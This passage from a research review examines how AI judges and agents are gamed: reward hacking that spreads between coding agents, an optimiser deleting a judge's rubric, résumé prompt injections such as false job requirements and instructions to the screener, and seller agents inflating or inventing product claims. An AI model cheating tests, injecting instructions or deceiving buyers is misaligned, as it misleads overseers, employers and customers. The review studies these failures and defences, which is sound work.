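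The same trend appeared with harmless choices of coding style. Across four versions and 14 sets of coding tasks, the models increasingly sided with the grader over users, the company's leadership or EU law. Conflicts that did not involve the grader showed little change. The tendency to side with the grader also rose in models that had learned to cheat on programming tests. On one style choice, the average shift towards the grader was 33 percentage points for the ordinary gpt-oss-120b and 86 for a version whose training rewarded cheating. For Kimi K2.5, the shift rose from 2 to 15 points.

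The trend comes from a single training run, and the versions had no safety training, so the results do not show how the released o3 behaves. The documents described an automatic code grader, so the results may not apply to language-model judges in hiring or peer review. Still, the trend fits the idea that reinforcement learning can reward attention to the grader as a general strategy.

### Optimising against a judge without training

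An agent can learn to please a judge without any change to its model's weights. The simplest way is to write many answers and submit the one the judge rates highest. Zhou had a small model write 16 solutions to each of 120 programming problems and used the same model's verdicts to choose among them. The gap between the judge's acceptance rate and the share of chosen programs that passed their tests grew from 20 percentage points with one candidate to 59 with 16. The share that passed rose only from 27% to 29%.

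An agent can also learn to please a judge when another model rewrites its instructions. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes months of running such self-improving agents on contract review and other work. One judge checked whether an agent's explanation of a faulty clause matched a human reviewer's. The model rewriting the agent's instructions changed them so that every explanation began with stock phrases full of terms this judge favoured. The pass rate rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the agent became no better at finding faulty clauses.

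In another loop, the optimising model deleted the rubric from a judge of code quality that it was supposed to improve. The judge stopped returning scores, and the surrounding software recorded each missing score as a 3 out of 5. Because human ratings clustered near the middle, the average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92, and the system adopted the broken judge. Wahi reports single runs on sets of 9 to 100 cases, so the exact percentages are uncertain. But in both loops, optimisation led to a better score through a shortcut that nobody had suggested.

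### Cheating that spreads between agents

Agents can also pick up an exploit from one another. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents whose weights stayed fixed. Each agent had to solve a programming problem with one faulty test that correct code would fail. The instructions forbade tailoring code to the tests and told agents to report any task they could not complete. Agents in teams could read a record of their teammates' code, labeled by whether the system had accepted it.

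Agents working alone cheated 7% of the time, while 33% of agents in teams cheated in the first round, when the record was still empty. The team agents cheated more because they were told, in one sentence, that the system would accept code that passed the visible tests. Of 68 lone agents given the same sentence, 30 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents who were not given it. Once the record showed an accepted cheat, 94% of the agents who saw it cheated too, while 4% of those who saw only honest work did.

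Rejecting the cheat helped only partly. In one experiment, an AI reviewer decided what to accept and approved 1 of 172 cheats. Even so, 59 of the 172 agents (34%) that then saw the cheat in the record cheated themselves. The record showed them a working method even when the reviewer had rejected it. In the other experiments that labelled submissions, software assigned the labels, so most of the evidence concerns faulty tests rather than a language model's judgement.

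Vaid also planted one cheating agent in each of 12 networks of 256 agents, where every agent saw unlabelled code from six neighbours. Of the agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. When honest agents posted no warnings, the share of cheats rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds. On a second problem, however, none of the 3,055 agents cheated. Cheating carried over more strongly within a single conversation, where 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on a new problem, compared with 32% of those that had seen an empty record. This effect largely disappeared when a fresh agent took over with only written notes.

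The pattern held for every OpenAI model in the study and for two open models. Claude Opus 5.5, the only Anthropic model in the study, never cheated and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat. However, Vaid cites other research in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5.

These agents were teammates working on programming problems, whereas rival contestants usually can't read each other's submissions. Where they can, as on a public leaderboard that publishes winning entries, one wrongly accepted submission could teach the others to cheat. A warning works much better before agents see that the cheat was accepted. When an honest agent pointed out the faulty test and the record showed the cheat without a label, 20% of agents still cheated. When the record showed the cheat as accepted, 82% cheated despite the same warning.

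## Experiments on hiring screens

Job applicants get little feedback from an automated judge, but they can benefit without it if they write with a model whose output the judge scores highly. Researchers have measured this effect with résumés and have also tested what happens when applicants deliberately manipulate their profiles.

### Human and AI summaries of the same person

Xu and colleagues used 2,245 résumés from LiveCareer.com, a résumé-building website, that real job seekers had written before generative AI was common. Seven mainstream models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, and two very small ones read résumés with the opening summary removed and wrote new summaries of 30 to 80 words. Each model then picked the stronger of two summaries of the same person, shown in random order. One summary was its own, and the other was by a human or a different model. When judging, the models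 saw neither the rest of the résumé nor a job description, so the task was much narrower than screening a full application.

The researchers defined self-preference as a gap between two selection rates:

bias = P(judge picks its own summary) − P(judge picks the other summary)

Since the judge has to pick one, the two probabilities add up to 1, so a bias of 82% means the judge picks its own summary 91% of the time and the other one 9% of the time.

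Before any adjustment for quality, eight of the nine judges preferred their own summaries to the human ones, with a bias of 26% to 98%. The models' summaries may have been better written, so the researchers used a regression to estimate what each judge would choose if both summaries had the same length, tone, grammar and overlap with the rest of the résumé. Six of the seven mainstream models still had a bias of 67% to 82%, with GPT-4o the highest. Mistral 7B had a bias of 28%, and the smallest model, Llama 3.2 1B, had none.

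The results were mixed when models compared their own summaries with another model's. After the same adjustment, DeepSeek-V3 preferred its own summaries by 12% over GPT-4o's and by 15.5% over Llama 3.3 70B's. GPT-4o preferred DeepSeek's summaries to its own. Llama showed little preference either way, so an applicant screened by Llama would do about as well writing with GPT-4o as with Llama. Much of the bias against human summaries may therefore be a preference for AI writing in general. The experiment did not test this directly, because no judge compared a human summary with one by a model other than itself.

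### Whether the AI versions were simply better

Because a regression can adjust only for features that software can measure, 18 people each compared 30 pairs of summaries as a second check, without knowing who had written them. The three model judges in this check still chose their own summaries over human ones that people had rated as better. This is evidence of real bias, though only three people assessed each type of comparison. Where both summaries came from models, no bias was statistically significant by this standard.

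Xu and colleagues also had the models polish the human summary instead of writing a new one, which is closer to what many applicants do. The paper's coefficients imply that the bias of the same six models then fell to between 47% and 69%. In this version, three judges compared the models' revisions, and all three, including GPT-4o, preferred the other model's revision to GPT-4o's. Self-preference can't explain GPT-4o's choice, which suggests that the judges were reacting to some aspect of quality or style that the adjustment missed.

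Better writing can help an applicant even when no AI judge is involved. Wiles, Munyikwa and Horton (2025), in *Algorithmic writing assistance on jobseekers' resumes increases hires*, ran a field experiment with nearly half a million people who joined an online labour market in 2021. A random half got automatic suggestions on spelling, grammar and style, and were 8% more likely to find work than the rest. The employers were human and the tool did not generate text, so a model's preference for its own writing cannot explain the result. An earlier version of the paper, by van Inwegen, Munyikwa and Horton (2023), reports that employers later rated the two groups almost identically, at 8.84 and 8.835 out of 10. The researchers concluded that clear writing helps employers recognise ability. By that reasoning, a judge that prefers the clearer of two résumés may be working as intended.

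The 8% rise and the nine-in-ten rate at which a judge picks its own text measure different things, so their sizes can't be compared directly. When two summaries describe the same person, even a slight preference can decide every comparison. The nine-in-ten rate therefore shows how consistent the preference is, but it is little evidence of whether that preference could outweigh a difference in qualifications.

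Chen and Xiao (2026), in *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening*, set aside who wrote the text and tested the effect of presentation. They invented 102 candidates for 17 occupations and varied each résumé in four ways that kept the facts the same: padding, paragraphs instead of bullet points, AI polish, and errors typical of document conversion. The judges, all open models with at most 8 billion parameters, scored each résumé separately. The changes altered which of two candidates came out ahead, or whether they tied, in 28.5% to 45.6% of comparisons. For one judge, Qwen2.5 7B, conversion errors altered 47% of the results, more than the 40% altered by AI polish.

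Larger judges are more reliable when one candidate is clearly better. In *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, Claude Sonnet 4 picked the better-qualified candidate in 96% of pairs. But the models tested did not reliably declare a tie between equally qualified candidates, so writing style could affect which one they chose.

### A simulated shortlist

To estimate the effect on hiring, Xu and colleagues simulated shortlists for 24 occupations, with 30 runs for each. In every run they entered five people twice each, once with the human-written summary and once with a summary by the judge's own model. The judge chose four of the ten entries for interview. An unbiased judge would choose two of each kind on average. Averaged over three judges, applicants who used the judge's model were 23% to 60% more likely to be shortlisted, depending on the occupation. The advantage was largest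 in sales and accounting and smallest in fields such as agriculture.

The paper gives no formula for these percentages. If 60% means that AI summaries were selected 1.6 times as often as human ones, an average shortlist had about 2.5 AI summaries and 1.5 human ones. Elsewhere, the paper uses "more likely" for the difference between two selection rates. A difference of 60 percentage points would mean 3.5 AI summaries and 0.5 human ones.

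In the simulation, every human summary competed with a rewritten version of itself, which doesn't happen in a real applicant pool. The simulation did not adjust for writing quality, and nobody in it used a different model from the judge's. It therefore measures the advantage of an AI summary over a human one, but not how much of that advantage comes from matching the judge. The cover-letter experiment by Pagan and colleagues varied the writing model and compared different candidates, so it is a better guide to how much a mismatch between the writing model and the judge disadvantages a candidate. Both are laboratory results. The judges in the simulation date from 2024, and the newer judges that Yang and colleagues tested were about as likely to disfavour their own answers as to favour them.

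### Two remedies for self-preference

The first remedy was an instruction to ignore whether a person or an AI had written the text. The second was a majority vote among the judge and two small Llama models that had shown little self-preference. For comparison, the last column of the table gives the calculated bias that would remain if two coin flips replaced the small models.

| Judge | Original bias | With the instruction | With the vote | With two coin flips |
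|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 82% | 61% | 30% | 41% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 79% | 30% | 23% | 40% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 72% | 60% | 29% | 36% |

Xu and colleagues summarise these as relative reductions of 17% to 63%, although the largest reduction in their table, for Llama with the vote, is 71%. The instruction worked well only for Llama. Even with the instruction, GPT-4o picked its own summary about four times out of five.

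The vote reduced the bias more, but a vote can do this just by making verdicts more random. Two voters flipping coins would outvote the judge a quarter of the time, which would halve any bias but also halve the judge's ability to recognise good applicants. The small models reduced the bias more than coin flips would. But every test pair described a single person, so the experiment can't show whether the panel would still pick the better of two different applicants.

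### Deliberately manipulated profiles

Mu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *AI Security Beyond Core Domains*, tested whether adding text to an applicant's LinkedIn profile could improve an automated judge's assessment. They matched profiles with job advertisements and gave 150 of the pairs to judges, which labelled each applicant as no match, a potential match or a strong match. A manipulation succeeded if it raised the label. The researchers tested four types of added text: an instruction to the judge, keywords from the advertisement, invented work experience, and false changes to the job's requirements. They put each type in four positions: the beginning and end of the profile's "About" section, data fields such as the name, and the end of the document.

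False changes to the requirements were the most effective type of attack against most judges. Their success rate ranged from 33% with Claude 3.5 Haiku to 99.5% with GPT-5 at its lowest reasoning setting. Keywords were the least effective type and succeeded 7% to 23% of the time in ten of the twelve model settings. An attack's position mattered less than its type, and no position was the most vulnerable for every judge.

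More reasoning made some judges much harder to exploit but barely helped others. The average attack success rate against GPT-5 mini fell from about 95% at its lowest reasoning setting to 21% at the high setting. Against gpt-oss-120b, it was 30% at the low setting and 29% at the high setting.

The study compared manipulated profiles with the originals, not with profiles containing added harmless text. Presentation easily alters verdicts, so some of the successes may reflect unstable judges rather than the manipulation itself. This is most likely for GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini at their lowest settings, where even keywords succeeded more than 80% of the time.

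The clearest evidence of harm comes from a smaller test, in which three people with experience of technical hiring assessed 61 pairs of profile and job and unanimously rejected 19. The models rejected these applicants in 94.7% of cases without manipulation, but labelled them as potential or strong matches in 42.2% of cases with it.

Mu and colleagues tested two defences. One was an instruction to reject anyone who tries to cheat. The other was additional training on 10,000 general examples, none about hiring, which taught the model to detect instructions that do not belong in the material it is given. The table shows success rates for each type of manipulation, and its last column shows the share of unmanipulated applicants that the judge accepted.

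| Defence | False requirements | Invented experience | Instruction to judge | Keywords | Unmanipulated applicants accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80.9% | 41.1% | 30.6% | 16.3% | 46.2% |
| Instruction | 80.7% | 21.0% | 18.8% | 7.9% | 33.7% |
| Training | 54.6% | 24.5% | 16.0% | 12.3% | 35.9% |
| Both | 41.1% | 7.0% | 9.1% | 6.6% | 26.8% |

The instruction did almost nothing against false requirements. The two defences together halved the success rate of that type of attack, but the judge then accepted 42% fewer of the applicants who had not manipulated anything. Some of these additional rejections may have been deserved, since the human assessors agreed on a label for only 20 of the 61 pairs. All these tests were static. Later sections cover hidden text in real résumés and defences built for hiring.

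Even without manipulation, an applicant's chances depended heavily on which model the employer used. In a comparison of 463 pairs, a small DeepSeek model accepted 80% of applicants, while Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted 20%.

Baxi and colleagues tested whether manipulation could move a less qualified applicant past more qualified ones. Their pool had five applicants with ten years of experience and five with five years. When one of the less experienced applicants included a command to the judge, DeepSeek-V3.2 moved that applicant up by 6.5 places on average, and GPT-4o mini by 2.6. Self-praise without a command moved the applicant up by 3.0 places with DeepSeek and had no effect with GPT-4o mini.

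### When every applicant uses the same tool

Baxi and colleagues tested the effect of self-promotional text in a pool of ten equally qualified applicants. With DeepSeek as the judge, a single applicant who added the text rose by about four places, but the gain was close to zero once about 80% of the pool had added it. The gain shrinks partly because ten applicants can't all move up a list of ten. A near-zero gain does not show that the ranking is as accurate as it would be without the added text.

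If every applicant used the judge's model, self-preference should give none of them an advantage. An applicant who still wrote without AI would then be at a disadvantage against all the others. These are inferences, because the simulated shortlists always had equal numbers of human and AI summaries. Xu and colleagues also suggest that the style of the dominant models could become entrenched over repeated rounds of hiring, but nobody has yet measured this.

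There is better evidence on how AI writing tools affect what employers can learn from applications, though the employers studied were human. *Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2025) examined more than five million applications on Freelancer.com, which launched a cover-letter generator in April 2023. Workers wrote about 17% of letters with the tool, and the correlation between how well a letter matched the job and whether the employer replied fell by 52%. It also fell for letters written without the tool, so workers who tailored their own letters gained less from doing so. Employers relied more on workers' reputation scores, whose correlation with replies rose by 22%, which may make it harder for newcomers to find work.

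Cui and colleagues found no change in overall hiring, completed jobs or wages. In Galdin and Silbert's simulation, the most able workers lost many jobs, but this is a more extreme case because the simulation assumed that letters had become completely uninformative. Cowgill and colleagues' laboratory result lies between the two. They found that applicants' access to ChatGPT made screening 4% to 9% less accurate, according to *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026).

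The correlation fell more among experienced employers, perhaps because they noticed sooner that a well-matched letter no longer meant much. An automated judge with fixed instructions would probably keep rewarding polish until someone changed its instructions or model. Human readers may even penalise AI writing. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) found that AI improved applicants' essays, but that applicants who submitted AI-written essays were less likely to be admitted than similar applicants who did not use AI. Using AI could therefore improve an applicant's chances with an automated screen but reduce them with the person who reads the shortlist.

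Convergence on one tool does not necessarily save applicants effort. In the theoretical model of *Screening AI-equipped applicants* (2026), applicants can inflate their reports at a cost. The paper shows that the best screening rule for the employer can impose substantial costs on applicants even when their reports no longer improve selection.

Cohen, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *Two Tickets are Better than One*, propose that the employer also run every résumé through a writing model, to reduce the advantage of applicants with better tools. This would not restore information the applicants' own tools had removed. If all the summaries read alike, the judge would have to compare more candidates who look equal on paper. The models in *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* often chose between such candidates anyway, and selected some demographic groups more often than others.

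## Simulated markets where AI sellers compete for AI buyers

An AI agent that shops for its user is an automated judge, because it reads what several sellers have written and chooses which one to buy from. Sellers can adapt more easily than job applicants because they can see how often customers choose them and can rewrite a product description at any time. A purchase also usually shows the buyer whether the seller's claims were true, an advantage that employers lack. The markets below are all simulations, in which researchers control what each side knows and can measure what a bad choice costs.

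### Sellers that inflate their claims unprompted

In *Toolflation*, Tang, Bai and colleagues (2026) built two markets from scrapers sold in a public store called Apify. Scrapers are software tools that collect data from websites. Ten competed to answer questions about Amazon products, such as a product's bestseller rank, and another ten competed to answer questions about Instagram accounts. The best Amazon tool could answer 92% of the questions, while four of the ten could answer none. A buyer choosing at random would have succeeded 28% of the time, and one that always chose a suitable tool would have succeeded 98% of the time.

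The buyers were two coding agents, Claude Code running Claude Opus 5 and Codex running GPT-5.6 Sol. For each question, they saw only a description of each tool, at most 300 characters long and in random order, with no vendor names, prices or sales figures. Each question started a new session, so the buyers had no memory of which tools had failed before.

A seller agent for each tool could rewrite the tool's description before each of 19 rounds. The seller saw a real sample of its tool's output, all the current descriptions and the previous round's sales. Its objective was to be selected more often in the next round, and its instructions neither encouraged exaggeration nor asked for honesty. With all five models tested as sellers, the agents ended up promising more kinds of data than the vendors had in their original descriptions.

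To check these promises, the researchers ran every tool on 30 products or accounts before the market opened and recorded which of 12 kinds of data it returned. A language model then listed what each description promised, and a second model agreed with it on at least 97% of a sample of these decisions. A promise counted as overclaimed if the tool returned the data for fewer than half of the 30 targets, and as unsupported if the data was missing from the sample the seller had seen. Unsupported promises are treated separately because they go against the seller's own evidence, whereas a seller can overclaim in good faith. The unsupported measure is a little harsh on two of the twenty sellers. Their tools never produced a usable sample, so any specific promise they made counted as unsupported.

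The original Amazon descriptions averaged 0.4 overclaimed items. By the last five rounds, the average had risen to between 0.9 and 1.6 for four of the seller models and to 5.6 for Gemini 3.8 Flash. The Gemini sellers also copied their most successful rivals, and in one round six of the ten descriptions opened with the same sentence. The table gives the Amazon results for the last five rounds.

| Sellers' model | Best tool's share of sales | Success with Claude Code as buyer | Success with Codex as buyer |
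|---|---|---|---|
| None (vendors' original descriptions) | 63% | 87–88% | 89% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 70% | 92% | 91% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 49% | 93% | 83% |
| Grok 4.6 | 47% | 94% | 89% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 21% | 90% | 87% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 11% | 31% | 29% |

With Gemini sellers, buyers did barely better than chance on Amazon, and on Instagram their success fell from 74–80% to 40%. The tool descriptions had become so similar that for 61% to 79% of the questions, buyers chose whichever tool came first in a randomly ordered list, which amounted to choosing at random.

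With the other four models, buyers lost little or nothing, and in 11 of 16 markets they did better than with the original descriptions. A description that lists what a tool returns is useful even if the list is slightly too long. The best tool still often lost customers, mostly to other capable tools, so sellers can be harmed even when buyers are not. Buyers also differed in ways the averages don't show. With GPT-5.6 Sol sellers, the best Amazon tool ended with 90% of Claude Code's choices and 8% of Codex's.

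One Amazon tool was a database of merchants' contact details, which could not answer any of the questions. The Claude Code buyer never chose it when its Gemini seller described it as a contact database, but chose it up to 53 times in a round when the seller presented it as a product scraper. The seller twice went back to a more accurate description, and each time sales stopped until it copied the product scrapers again.

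The Gemini sellers' behaviour was easy to change through their instructions. In shorter reruns on Amazon, adding one sentence that asked sellers to claim only what their tool returns raised buyers' success from 41% to 94%. Telling sellers that their revenue depended entirely on being selected lowered it from 41% to 30%. Neither change made much difference with GPT-5.6 Sol. But vendors write their sellers' instructions, and a vendor that profits from inflated claims has little reason to ask for accurate ones. Asking may not always work either. Tang and colleagues cite *Paying for Honesty without Knowing the Truth* (2026), in which merchant agents told to beat a rival claimed features their products lacked, even when instructed to be honest.

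The collapse happened under conditions that favoured inflation. A buyer with a memory or access to customer ratings would probably have stopped using the contact database after a few failures. All ten sellers in a market also ran on the same model, so the experiment does not show how one inflating seller would do among nine restrained ones.

### What one seller can gain from better wording

In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) let one seller change its product description while its rivals kept theirs. Their simulator, ACES, shows a buying agent a mock shop page with eight products in one category, such as toothpaste or washing machines. The researchers recorded each product's share of 200 purchases, then gave a seller agent the page, those shares and the features of one product. The seller had to rewrite that product's description to appeal to the buyer,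 without inventing features or adding irrelevant keywords. The researchers then repeated the 200 trials with the new description.

The product's share rose by an average of 2.7 percentage points with Claude Sonnet 4 as the buyer, 5.6 with GPT-4.1 and 4.8 with Gemini 2.5 Flash. The new description made no statistically significant difference in three quarters of the combinations of product and buyer, but it added between 9 and 24 points in the rest. A mousepad, for example, gained 21.8 points with GPT-4.1. Each product got only one rewrite, but a real seller could keep trying until one worked, since a rewrite takes almost no effort.

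Parts of the page that the seller doesn't write had larger effects. For a product with a 10% chance of selection, an "Overall Pick" badge from the shop raised the chance to 24% with Claude, 20% with GPT-4.1 and 43% with Gemini. A rating 0.1 stars higher raised it to between 15% and 20%. Claude was about five times as likely to choose a product from the middle of the top row as from the bottom right corner, and instructions to ignore position did little to reduce such preferences. A seller might therefore gain more by manipulating its ratings than by improving its description, though the experiment did not test this.

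A seller's knowledge of the buyer can also go out of date. When Google replaced a preview version of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release, the model switched from favoring products in the bottom row to favoring those in the top row.

### Fast replies and false credentials

Buyers in both of these experiments chose from a fixed list. In *Magentic Marketplace*, a simulation from Microsoft, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) had buying agents search for businesses, exchange messages with them, receive offers and pay. The customers were invented people looking for a Mexican restaurant or a building contractor. The simulator scored each purchase as

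U = V × F − P

where P is the price, V is what the order is worth to the customer, and F is 1 if the business meets every requirement and 0 otherwise. The researchers set V at twice the average price. If a dinner costs $20 on average, it is worth $40, and a suitable offer at $18 leaves the customer $22 better off. A $15 dinner at a restaurant without the parking the customer asked for leaves the customer $15 worse off, so accepting a bad offer is much more costly than missing a small discount.

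Buying agents accepted the first offer they received 60% to 100% of the time. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so every time in some conditions. GPT-4.1, when hiring contractors, was the most open to later offers, but it still accepted 60% of first offers and 13% of third ones. GPT-4.1, Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash showed almost no preference for the first business in a list of search results, so this was not a general preference for whatever comes first. The agents seem to have stopped looking once they had an acceptable offer, so a business in such a market could gain more from replying quickly than from offering something better.

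The acceptance rates alone don't show how much customers lost, because accepting the first offer does no harm if later offers are no better. Indirect evidence suggests that they did lose. When the search returned 100 businesses instead of three, customers' total benefit fell by 4% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 on minimal reasoning, and 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. Bansal and colleagues suspect that the agents contacted more unsuitable businesses and then accepted early offers from them, but the experiment did not separate this from other effects of a longer list.

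The researchers also wrote misleading descriptions for some businesses, using invented awards, invented popularity, false warnings about competitors, or a weaker or stronger prompt injection. Sonnet 4.5 resisted nearly all of them. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash were mostly resistant, although the stronger injection had some effect on Gemini. With GPT-4o and two smaller open models, gpt-oss-20b and Qwen3-4B, the injections often diverted every payment to the manipulating business. Invented awards and popularity also worked on the two open models. This was a static test, so a seller that kept experimenting might still manipulate Sonnet.

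### Models trained to win customers and votes

A developer can also train a seller's model on its sales results. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) had two small models, Qwen3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B, write pairs of sales pitches for real Amazon products. GPT-4o mini played twenty customers with different personalities, who each picked the pitch they preferred. El and Zou then trained the models to write more like the pitch most customers chose. In a variant called text feedback, the models also learned to predict the customers' comments. El and Zou ran the same experiment with campaign statements for real political candidates and social media posts about news stories.

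They then compared the trained models with the originals on new products, candidates and stories. GPT-4o checked every text against the product description, biography or article it was based on to find false claims, and human raters validated these checks. The table gives the results for text feedback. A gain of 5 points means the trained model won 55% of its contests with the original.

| Task | Model | Gain in win rate | False content before → after |
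|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 0.5 points | 0.9% → 1.3% |
| Sales | Llama | 5.9 points | 2.3% → 2.6% |
| Elections | Qwen | 3.0 points | 5.7% → 7.2% |
| Elections | Llama | 4.9 points | 5.1% → 6.4% |
| Social media | Qwen | 7.5 points | 1.7% → 4.8% |
| Social media | Llama | 2.4 points | 7.8% → 5.5% |

El and Zou emphasise relative increases, the largest of which is 189%, for Qwen on social media. With one post for each of 1,024 test stories, that would be about 32 more posts with false content, which is unlikely to be chance. Llama's increase on the sales task is about three more pitches out of 1,024, which could easily be chance. Llama's social media posts became more successful and were less often false.

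The abstract pairs a 6.3% increase in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but these figures come from two different training methods. With the method that increased sales by 6.3%, deceptive marketing rose by 5.7%. Together, the results suggest that training on customers' choices can increase false claims even when the models are told to stay truthful, but the evidence for this effect in sales is weak.

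The training made the pitches more persuasive to people: human participants preferred the trained Llama's pitches in 56% of 925 comparisons. Llama had therefore learned more than how to appeal to a quirk of GPT-4o mini, unlike the models in earlier experiments that pleased their judge without getting better at the task. However, the more persuasive pitches were not necessarily more informative.

### Reputation and guarantees

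In the markets described so far, dishonest sellers did not get a bad reputation. *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (Lei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) added customer ratings, and its buyers and sellers, all running GPT-4o, remembered earlier rounds. Sellers chose whether to produce high- or low-quality goods and which quality to advertise. Buyers learned the true quality only after paying.

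The platform fixed the prices so that sellers earned the most by lying. A seller earned $4 on an honest high-quality item, $1 on an honest low-quality item, and $6 on a low-quality item sold as high-quality. The deceived buyer lost $4. With ratings alone, sellers misrepresented the item in an average of 46 of the 357 purchases in a run, or about 13%.

The researchers also asked sellers about their plans before they acted. Every seller intended to exploit the end of the simulation, when a bad rating could no longer hurt it, and 63% planned to escape a bad record by returning under a new identity. These answers are weaker evidence than sales, because asking a seller about a plan may suggest the plan to it. But Lei and colleagues cite research showing similar behavior among human sellers on eBay, whose negative feedback rose by 44% before they left the site.

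A second version of the market let sellers back a claim with a deposit, which was $8 for a claim of high quality. A buyer could pay $1 to challenge the claim and received the deposit if it was false. A seller that lies under such a guarantee earns $6 if nobody challenges it and loses $2 if somebody does. If buyers challenge a share p of its sales, it earns on average

6 − 8p

which is less than the honest $4 once p exceeds a quarter. Buyers have good reason to challenge a lie, since a successful challenge turns their $4 loss into a $3 gain.

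With the guarantee available, total sales rose, while misrepresented purchases fell from 46 to 14 per run, or 3% of sales. Sellers' total profit rose by about a third, and buyers' total benefit nearly doubled. Each version had only five runs.

The guarantee helped less when the researchers added messages about aggressive price competition. Misrepresented purchases averaged 8.0 per run with the guarantee and 9.8 without it, which is no clear difference. These figures can't be compared directly with the earlier 46, because sellers in the original market could not exchange messages. The design also assumes that a challenge always reveals the truth. That is realistic for a scraper that either returns a price or doesn't, but much less so for a consultant's advice.

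### How the markets differ

The sellers' persuasiveness seems to matter less than whether buyers can find out that a claim is false and whether the seller then suffers for it. The table includes *A Cue's Hidden Price* (Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo, 2026), which reports an audit of one-sentence sales claims.

| Study | Who adapts | Verification of claims | Reputation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tang and colleagues | All sellers, over 19 rounds | Researchers run the tools, but buyers never see the results | None |
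| Allouah and colleagues | One seller, once | Seller has instructions not to invent features | Ratings shown, but purchases don't change them |
| Bansal and colleagues | Nobody | Researchers write the false claims themselves | None |
| El and Zou | Sellers, through training | GPT-4o checks pitches after training | None |
| Lei and colleagues | Buyers and sellers, through memory | Buyers see true quality after paying and can challenge guaranteed claims | Ratings accumulate |
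| Buecheler and colleagues | Nobody | Researchers treat every claim as true | Ratings shown, but equal for both products |

Buyers lost the most when all the sellers adapted and nothing carried over from one purchase to the next. These conditions resemble buying from unfamiliar sellers, as many agents may do when new tools appear constantly, more than buying from an established shop with years of reviews. Only Lei and colleagues let both sides adapt, and they used a single 2024 model and two levels of quality, so there is little evidence on how quickly capable buyers would learn to distrust inflated descriptions.

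Competition may also limit what manipulators gain. *Adversarial Search Engine Optimization for Large Language Models* (2025), a study of AI search assistants described by Buecheler and colleagues, found that recommendation rates fell for all products as more sellers attacked, even though each seller had a reason to attack.

### Legitimate persuasion and deception

Advertising is supposed to influence buyers, so a change in an agent's choice does not show that anything has gone wrong. Buecheler and colleagues measured how much a true statement can influence a buying agent. They gave the agent two products with the same price, rating and specifications, and added one sentence to one product's description. They then raised that product's price until the agent chose it only half the time. The increase, as a percentage of the original price, is the sentence's "price-equivalent".

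When GPT-4o chose headphones, a recommendation from audio experts was worth 19.8% of the price, a claim to be a bestseller with more than 10,000 customers was worth 12.9%, and a claim that few were left in stock was worth 1.6%. At equal prices, the agent always chose the product with the bestseller claim, but it also nearly always chose a product with an extra neutral sentence, which was worth only 2.0%. Many bias tests count choices at equal prices, which would have made the bestseller claim and the neutral sentence look about equally powerful.

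Some of this influence is reasonable. A recommendation from experts in the right field added 21.6% to the value of a coffee machine, while the same reference to audio experts added only 1.9%. The agent was apparently treating the sentence as information about the product, not just reacting to the word "recommended".

Some AI buyers value a product differently depending on how the same fact is framed. GPT-4o valued headphones 22.3% more when the description gave the proportion of buyers who keep them rather than the proportion who return them. That is about $29 on headphones costing $130. The effect was 7.6% for Claude Sonnet and zero for Llama 3.3 70B, so not every language model buyer is affected. These percentages are rough, since each test used only six pairs of products and some estimates shifted by up to 8 percentage points when the researchers reworded the task.

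Whether a seller lied is therefore a separate question from whether a buyer lost. Framing can cost a buyer money without any false statement, and most sellers in the tool markets made some false claims that did buyers little harm. The Gemini sellers are the clearest case of deception that harmed buyers, because their own samples contradicted their claims and buyers ended up with tools that did not work. The rewritten descriptions in ACES count as ordinary persuasion if the seller followed its instructions.

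False claims are also easier to police than selective framing. A platform that runs its sellers' tools could publish what each tool returns, as Tang and colleagues propose. This would expose an inflated list, but a selectively framed fact would pass the check. A later section covers detectors that look for manipulative descriptions in general.

### Written bids for contracts

Text scored by a language model could affect more money per decision in procurement than in any other setting, but there is little experimental evidence about this use. In the scoring auctions described earlier, a formula combined price with a quality score. A language model could produce that score by reading the proposals.

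McKinley, Dohmen and Castillo (2026) tested how models score real proposals in *Do Humans and GAI See Eye to Eye?*, published in the Journal of Business Logistics. According to Supply Chain Now's *AI Is Good at Picking Qualified Suppliers*, they compared how three reasoning models (OpenAI's o3, Grok-3-Mini and DeepSeek R1) and experienced procurement staff scored 123 bids for 31 complex IT contracts with the State of Ohio. The models agreed fairly well with the staff on whether a bid met the basic requirements, such as certifications and mandatory specifications. On qualities that set bidders apart, such as innovation, past experience and approach to the work, the same model could give the same bid meaningfully different scores on a second reading.

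This instability matters because most serious bidders meet the minimum requirements, so the less reliable part of the score decides who wins. It also makes the judge harder to study if a bidder gets only one score, but a bidder with a copy of the judge could run it many times and average out the noise. The buyer could average several scores too, but that would not remove a bias that all the runs share. Supply Chain Now suggests having a person read any bid whose scores differ widely between runs.

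No bidder in the study adapted to the models or tried to manipulate them. The study compared the models against human scores, not against how well the winning suppliers later performed. It is therefore evidence about a judge's reliability, not about how easily a contestant could exploit it.

There is more research on agents that bid or set prices in numbers. Lei and colleagues cite *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (2025), which found that AI agents can coordinate and collude in auctions. But a fixed rule picks the winner of such an auction from the numbers, so a bidder has no reader to mislead. The results therefore provide little evidence about whether a well-written proposal could beat a better offer.

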